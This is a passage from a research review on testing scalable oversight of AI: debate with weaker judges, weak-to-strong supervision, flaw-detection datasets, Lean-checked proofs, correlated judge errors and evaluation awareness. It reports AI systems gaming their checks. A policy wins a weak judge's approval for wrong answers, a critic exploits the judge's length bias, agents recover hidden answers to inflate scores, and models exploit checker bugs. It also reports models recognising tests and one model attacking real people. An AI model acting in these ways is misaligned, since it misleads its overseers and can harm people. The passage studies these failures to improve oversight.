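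Elasky and colleagues tested judges that lacked skill. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. The researchers determined the correct verdicts by running the programs on test cases or comparing the puzzle answers with the exact solutions. The baseline, open consultancy, had no critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

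| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

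Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, though the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

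*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human judges on unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 subtopics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

Debate improved these judges' accuracy and consultancy did not, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The debate group started at 41%, so with two options it would have improved by guessing at random. Judging by the published percentages, each group probably had fewer than a hundred people, so the gap between the final scores of 58% and 49% could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on related questions rose from 51% to 58%, which the researchers describe as a transfer of the benefit, but they report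 a p-value of 1.0.

Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46% to 65%. Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

The false side may also have been too easy to detect. The researchers required each debater to argue consistently for one position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same one. A model that argues for a falsehood because it was told to is probably less likely to mislead a judge than one that has learned to deceive.

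### A weaker model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. Their procedure at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on those labels, errors included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
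3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak performance to the ceiling that the large model covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling, which can still be well below perfect accuracy.

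Large models almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest ones often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%, but adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80%. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. The answers counted as correct on this task were human preferences, so a high score would have shown agreement with people, not necessarily good judgement.

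Burns and colleagues list two important differences between their set-up and people supervising superhuman models, and both could make the results too optimistic:

- **Imitation.** Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may learn to reproduce their supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small ones. Larger students actually copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.
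- **Pretraining leakage.** The large models had probably seen people do similar tasks in their training text, which makes the ability easier to bring out. Superhuman skills may have no such examples.

To partly address the leakage problem, they used an old image classifier to supervise newer vision models that had never seen any labels, and the newer models still far outperformed it. They also suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models, to see whether human errors have similar effects.

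A method can also end up using the answer key. When Burns and colleagues used correct answers to stop training at the best moment, PGR on the language tasks rose by 15 percentage points. They rightly excluded this result, because a real supervisor could not know when to stop. They checked methods against the key many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half the language tasks for later testing.

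PGR is hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to calculate it. When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, a small change in the student's accuracy changes PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one extra percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.5 to PGR.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that the choice of the lower end matters too. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using the approval of a weaker, fixed judge as the reward. They used the correct answers only for scoring and in a comparison run that set the ceiling. With the judge alone, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic trained to point out mistakes kept the judge reliable for much longer.

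The peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% in the comparison run. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, from

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

This formula starts from the unassisted method's score instead of the weak supervisor's. The weak supervisor here is the judge model, which could solve 66.7% of the problems on its own. Measured from that baseline, debate recovers 76% of the gap, and training without a critic already recovers 56%. Both calculations are valid, but the 45% is not comparable with the figures of Burns and colleagues.

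The two-point gain at the peak also matters less than the method's stability afterwards. A developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked, so a method that stays near its best is much safer. But the critic had to be limited to 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments.

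Later studies have found that weak supervision often works less well under new conditions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model usually recovered less of the gap when its training data differed from the weak model's. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes how confidently wrong labels can derail training in such cases, and proposes learning which of the weak model's labels to trust.

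In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise PGR. Two people first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a data set of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

The gain was real but partly specific to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production-scale training, it improved results by half a point, which was within the noise.

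The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the weak supervisor and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some recovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were in effect tuning on the test set, because they could submit as often as they liked. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence for the method than the score of 0.97.

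### Solutions with known flaws

An overseer can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and most oversight experiments would count this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban in which experts have identified the errors. Models made some of these errors unprompted, while others come from experts or from models told to insert an error.

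The tester shows the overseer a solution and asks whether it is correct and, if not, what is wrong with it. The table compares the best of eight AI models with human experts. The score for the verdict is F1, which is high only if the overseer accepts most of the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones. The score for naming the error is the share of flawed items where the overseer's explanation matched the experts' annotation. For Lojban and surgery, the overseer judged each sentence separately.

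| Data set | Verdict: best model | Verdict: experts | Naming the error: best model | Naming the error: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Arguments about programs: right verdict, wrong reasons | – | – | 0.40 | 0.26 |

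The two tasks measure different abilities. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at explaining what was wrong. The last row is the most worrying for oversight because these arguments reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and even the best model missed the fault in 60% of them. However, the experts often disagreed with one another about these arguments, so the answer key may be ambiguous.

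AI's apparent large advantage in the medical comparison rests on one clinician's score. The set has 62 correct and 160 flawed solutions, so someone who called every solution correct would have an F1 of 0.44, not far below the clinician's 0.55. The answer key came from several clinicians, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a panel might have scored higher.

Planted flaws may differ from those that matter most, because a model that has learned to deceive its overseer might make errors that neither an expert nor an obedient model would think to insert. The experts may also miss some errors when annotating, so an overseer who finds one of these may get no credit.

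Testers can avoid the artificiality by collecting errors that AI systems make on real problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses four AI systems' attempts at research-level mathematics, with each proof refereed by two or three mathematicians. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. However, an overseer who rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time, and three correct proofs are far too few to measure how often an overseer rejects correct proofs.

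### Specialists who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* also describes how to collect answers from specialists who can only rule options out. For each question, the tester picks one of the K options at random and asks the specialist responsible for that option whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives the full answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Picking at random stops specialists from rejecting only the absurd options.

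Suppose a model sorts 100 medical cases into four groups of diseases, and a specialist in one randomly chosen group checks whether each case belongs to that group. The specialists will say "yes" in about 25 cases and "no" in about 75. If the model chose the rejected group in 6 of the 75 "no" cases, or 8%, the formula given earlier puts its accuracy at 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%. If it also chose the confirmed group in 20 of the 25 "yes" cases, those cases give a separate estimate of 80%.

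The tester can combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The 76% estimate has a standard error of 9.4 percentage points and the 80% estimate has a standard error of 8 points, so their weights are 0.42 and 0.58. The combined estimate is 78%, with a standard error of about 6 points.

A rejection contains less information than a full answer. To match the precision of n full answers, the tester needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of answer options and A is the model's true accuracy. Matching 100 full answers takes 350 rejections with four options and 80% accuracy, and 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

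The experiments show the same pattern. On medical exam questions, 300 rejections gave an accuracy of 92.7% with a standard error of 2.7 points, and the full key also gave 92.7%. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, rejections gave 11% with a standard error of 16 points, while full answers gave 19% with a standard error of 7 points.

The researchers generated the "no" answers in these experiments from the existing answer keys, without using specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If a model is right 80% of the time and 2% of the rejections wrongly exclude the right answer, the estimated accuracy falls to about 76% with four options and 56% with 16. The researchers mention variants of the method that allow for noisy labels, and anyone using it with many options would probably need one.

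### Proofs that a computer can check

All these methods need someone to know at least part of the answer in advance. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify an answer afterwards. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks every logical step. Checking the steps requires no understanding of the subject, so the program can check proofs that no human could realistically referee.

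An experimenter could test oversight by having an AI system write a proof in ordinary language and asking the overseer to accept or reject it. The experimenter would then have the proof translated into Lean and score the overseer against the Lean checker's result. Neither the overseer nor the experimenter would need to know beforehand whether the proof was correct.

There are now enough checked proofs to make such tests practical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude produced a complete formal proof of the theorem in about eleven days, using 13 million lines and only Lean's three standard axioms. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 formal statements of theorems from a leading journal. By October 2, 2026, one AI system had proved 40 of them in Lean.

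A checked proof settles only the formal statement, and that statement may be wrong. After people had written and reviewed the 50 statements, AI audits found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers fixed all of these before release. Otherwise, an overseer who correctly rejected a flawed theorem might have lost points, because the formal version could be slightly different and true.

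A failed check is much harder to interpret than a successful one. *Magenta* (2026) explains that Lean may reject a proof because the mathematics is wrong or because someone mistranslated a correct argument. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label a large collection of ordinary-language proofs, then had Claude Opus 5 read 100 of them without seeing the labels. Claude disputed only one of the 52 proofs that Lean had accepted, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

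The researchers therefore removed the 35.8% of incorrect attempts that had first failed because of the translation. This left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs. Without this step, a tester could wrongly conclude that a careful overseer was missing errors.

The checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a since-patched bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) warns that language models have found such bugs and used them to cheat, but says a formalised proof is still much more likely to be correct than a long informal one.

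With those precautions, accepted proofs are probably the best answer key for tests above human ability. But a proof checker cannot score an overseer who has to decide whether a research plan is sensible or a summary is misleading. Even within mathematics, the key includes only proofs that someone has managed to translate, and these may be clearer than the rest.

### When the key is a stronger model's opinion

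The audit in *LeanPRM* had no independent answer key. If Claude Opus 5 was right, 43% of the "incorrect" labels it read were wrong, though the true share would be lower if it overlooked errors. Some evidence suggests it was right, because it usually found nothing wrong with steps that the researchers had classed as translation failures and objected more often to those classed as mathematical errors. But only an independent check of the 20 disputed proofs could establish how many labels were wrong.

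A model's judgment can also affect the results of a test whose answer key came from experts. In *FindTheFlaws*, a Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the experts' description of the error. Recchia and colleagues warn that this grader may favour certain styles of explanation, so some differences between models could reflect that bias. The website-planning test by Zhou and colleagues relied on models even more.

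These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but their scores measure agreement with a particular model. To find out how much that matters, testers can have experts or a proof checker settle a random sample of the cases, including some where the overseer and the model agreed. Checking only the disagreements would miss every error that both made.

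## Where the climate tests and the AI tests correspond

Model-as-truth tests and sandwiching both make up for a missing answer by using a case where the answer is known. The researcher hides the answer from whoever would lack it in real use and reveals it only for scoring. The case is a simulated world in climate science, and in AI it is a set of questions that experts can answer or that have an answer key.

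| | Model-as-truth test (climate) | Sandwiching (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher is validating | A method for weighting or constraining an ensemble | A method for supervising a model more capable than its supervisors |
| What stands in for the truth | One model's simulated future | Experts' judgements or an answer key |
| Is that truth real? | No | Usually, though experts and keys can be wrong |
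| What the researcher withholds, and from whom | The stand-in model's future, from the method and from anyone tuning it | The right answers and anything the experts have written, from the supervisors |
| Baseline | Equal weights | People alone, the model alone, or people simply consulting the model |
| Leap from test to use | From models to the world, and to a later and warmer period | To more capable systems, and to questions nobody can answer |

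The climate test shows how a method copes with a large change, because the method has to predict a warm future from a cooler past. But that future comes from a model. In sandwiching, the answers are usually real, but the test includes only questions that somebody can answer, and experts can still outperform the AI model.

AI researchers can test part of the extrapolation they rely on by widening the gap between supervisor and model, as Burns and colleagues did when they used small models to supervise much larger ones. They could also develop a method on easy questions and score it once on hard ones, much as climate scientists can fit a method on cool years and test it on warm ones.

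### Errors that a real answer exposes

An error shared by every climate model cancels out when one model serves as the truth for the others, but it affects the scores when a test uses known correct answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent after accounting for the difficulty of the pairs.

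The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If Kohli had used any one of the models as the answer key for the other eight, all eight would have been marked correct on the pairs they got wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs. But in about half of the mistakes on the 51 pairs, the models labeled a pair a contradiction when the answer key did not, so they seem to share a bias.

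*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a similar check on 198 science questions. On six of them, the whole panel agreed on an answer that didn't match the key. The researchers inspected all six and counted four as genuine shared errors, about 2% of the questions. In one of the four, the models had all followed the convention of reporting enthalpy (a measure of heat content) per mole. The other two of the six show why the key should be checked as well as the models.

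So sandwiching has an advantage over the climate test here, but only on the questions in the answer key. On questions that experts can't answer, an AI researcher, like a climate scientist, can only compare models with one another. Applying the 2% to those questions would mean assuming that shared errors stay equally common as models improve and questions get harder.

The contrast is also less sharp than it appears in the table, because climate scientists can check their methods against a few real outcomes, and some AI researchers use another model's opinion as the correct answer.

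### When one model marks another's work

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

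These shared errors distort the scores when one model grades another model's answers. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks an answer right whenever it matches its own.

- A weaker model answers 60 correctly. The two are both wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them. They also share 55 right answers, so the weaker model scores 64.
- A stronger model answers 90 correctly. It and the judge are both wrong on 5 questions and give the same wrong answer on 3. They share 75 right answers, so the stronger model scores 78.

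The real difference of 30 points appears as 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is the bigger problem for scalable oversight, because the model being judged is supposed to be stronger than the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy:

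similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On two-option questions, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

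Nine judge models then marked free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this was legitimate, since good models resemble good judges partly because both are often right. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

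In one case, the judge was the largest of three Qwen models. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

Similarity also matters when a weak model labels training data for a stronger one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained less when its mistakes resembled its supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. They caution that this doesn't show that similarity causes the smaller gains.

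Their results also raise a problem with the performance gap recovered (PGR). Its ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on correct answers, but the weak supervisor knew some things that even this student did not, so Goel and colleagues estimate that the real ceiling is higher. Relative to the student's starting accuracy, the averages were:

- weak supervisor: +4.1 points
- student trained on the supervisor's labels: +7.4
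- usual ceiling: +11.2
- ceiling including the supervisor's extra knowledge: +14.1

From these averages, the student recovered 3.3/7.1, or 46%, of the gap with the usual ceiling, but only 33% with the higher one.

### Do better models share more errors?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

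Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies. Each picked the better response in 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more shared errors, because better judges make fewer errors to begin with. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they will both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs. The five weaker models in the same comparison were wrong 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16%. However, a second strong judge would miss about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 47% for the weaker judges.

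The stronger judges lost their advantage on 300 pairs about safety. The three were only 71% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so two of them would both be wrong on about 21% of the pairs, compared with about 19% for two weaker judges. Safety preferences are more open to dispute, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. Still, the stronger judges' poor results on safety are worrying, given how reliable they look on general questions.

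Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 was still worth only about two. The three strong judges of Hossain and colleagues were worth 1.4.

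The formula also applies to climate models. If the real climate is exchangeable with the models, the correlation between two models' errors is 0.5, so the average of an ensemble of any size estimates the truth no better than the average of two independent models would. Adding members alone does not solve this problem in either field. But the effective number describes only how much averaging reduces random error, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

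In practice, however, voting has shown little or no advantage over the best single model. Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A researcher who used the models' consensus as an answer key would therefore mark many right answers wrong.

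Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another type of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of that type.

### When the model notices the test

A climate model's developers may tune it to do well on a test, but the model does the same calculations whether or not anyone is going to score them. An AI system may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

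The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model may consider the possibility without concluding that it is true, and a model that does reach that conclusion may still behave as usual. cheema (2026) separates how often a model notices a test from how much this changes its behaviour, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In Anthropic's own audits, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts got a high score for test awareness, meaning that awareness seemed to influence a concrete choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the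 effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. So the 96% is a good reason to doubt a reassuring test result, but we can't use it to estimate how wrong the result is.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model passes 99% of the time, while an unsafe model passes 40% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 95% of the time if it does. Without recognition, a pass is about 2.5 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. With recognition, it is only 1.04 times as likely, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety. A failure is still five times as likely from the unsafe model.

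Bad behaviour in a test should therefore count even if the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend this after investigating an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

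Sandwiching can have the same problem. If the model makes fewer misleading arguments when a task looks like a test, the supervisors may do well because they had little to catch. The answer key would show that their final answers were right, but not whether they could have handled the model's behaviour in ordinary use. A model that deliberately underperformed would instead make the experts' lead look larger than it is.

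Some designs are less vulnerable to a model that behaves differently when it is tested. If the overseer has to find a flaw in a finished solution, the model that wrote the solution can no longer change it. Bowman and colleagues point out that in a debate, even a normally helpful model has an incentive to mislead when it argues for the wrong side. The tester therefore does not have to wait for it to misbehave. But an AI overseer could still recognise either kind of test and check more carefully than it normally would.

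### Leaving out whole families

Climate scientists remove a model's close relatives before using it as the truth. *DistressBench* (2026) tried something similar with AI judges. Of the 25 models it evaluated, 11 shared a developer with one of the judges, so it rescored those 11 without the related judge. The ranking hardly changed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.945 with the old one, the top model stayed the same, and no model moved more than five places.

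In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the judges favoured their own model families. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the overall measure of favouritism from 0.067 to 0.037, and leaving out any other judge increased it slightly. The favouritism remained in every case, so no single family was responsible for all of it.

Excluding models from the same family also leaves many shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Among the strongest models tested by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was about the same for models from different companies (0.42) as for models from the same company (0.40). A company's name therefore seems an even less reliable guide to independence than a climate institute's name.

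*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) comes closer to a leave-one-model-out test. The researchers trained a small classifier on the internal activity of 49 judge models, then used it to correct the verdicts of a fiftieth without any labelled examples from that judge. The correction raised agreement with people by 7.7 percentage points on one benchmark but lowered it by 0.7 and 3.1 points on two others. The test left out only one judge at a time, so models related to that judge could have remained among the 49.

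A stricter test would remove the whole family. Another option, proposed here, is to exclude models by how similar their errors are on a set of trusted questions, whatever company made them. Sanderson and colleagues did much the same with climate models.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Researchers have partly adopted this practice. Bowman and colleagues, for example, compared participants' stated confidence with their accuracy. But most oversight experiments still treat accuracy as the main result.

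The continuous ranked probability score used for climate projections also works for a verdict that is either right or wrong. It becomes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and a lower score is better. The participants' most confident combined votes on MMLU, which had a stated confidence of 99% and were right 81% of the time, would score 0.81 × 0.01² + 0.19 × 0.99², or 0.186. Lowering the stated confidence to 81% would reduce the score to 0.154 without changing any answers.

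For a panel of AI judges, the share of judges who agree can serve as the stated confidence. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Approving the study's unanimous verdicts without review would have meant accepting the 9.1% that were wrong.

### Blind submission

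The design that O'Reilly and colleagues used for climate methods could also be used to test oversight methods. Under this proposal, an organiser would write new questions, collect a model's answers, and send both to several research groups without the answer key. Each group would apply its own oversight method and submit its verdicts and stated confidence once. The organiser would then publish the key and score all the groups, along with a common baseline of people who simply consult the model.

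Allowing only one submission would prevent anyone from working out the answer key by trial and error, which some of Wen and colleagues' AI agents did. The questions would have to be new because a model may have seen published ones, with their answers, during training. Such a test would be expensive if every group had to recruit its own supervisors. It would still be worth running occasionally, because researchers currently have to compare oversight methods across studies that differ in their questions, models and baselines.

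### Keys from a newer generation

Another proposal is to record the verdicts that people or AI systems reach when supervising today's AI models, then have a later, more capable model grade those verdicts. This would be the closest equivalent to testing an old climate ensemble on newer climate models.

Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between their strongest models and the weaker ones. A much stronger model could therefore reveal many of the errors that weaker judges share. But the strongest models' errors had a correlation of more than 0.4 with one another, so a new model only slightly better than the old ones would probably repeat many of their mistakes.

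A better key would be an answer established later without relying on a model's opinion. For example, supervisors could judge an AI system's attempts at open mathematical problems now, and the researcher could score those judgments once each problem is settled. This would be much closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for. But the researcher would have to wait, as with real climate forecasts, and the problems that get settled may be easier than the rest.
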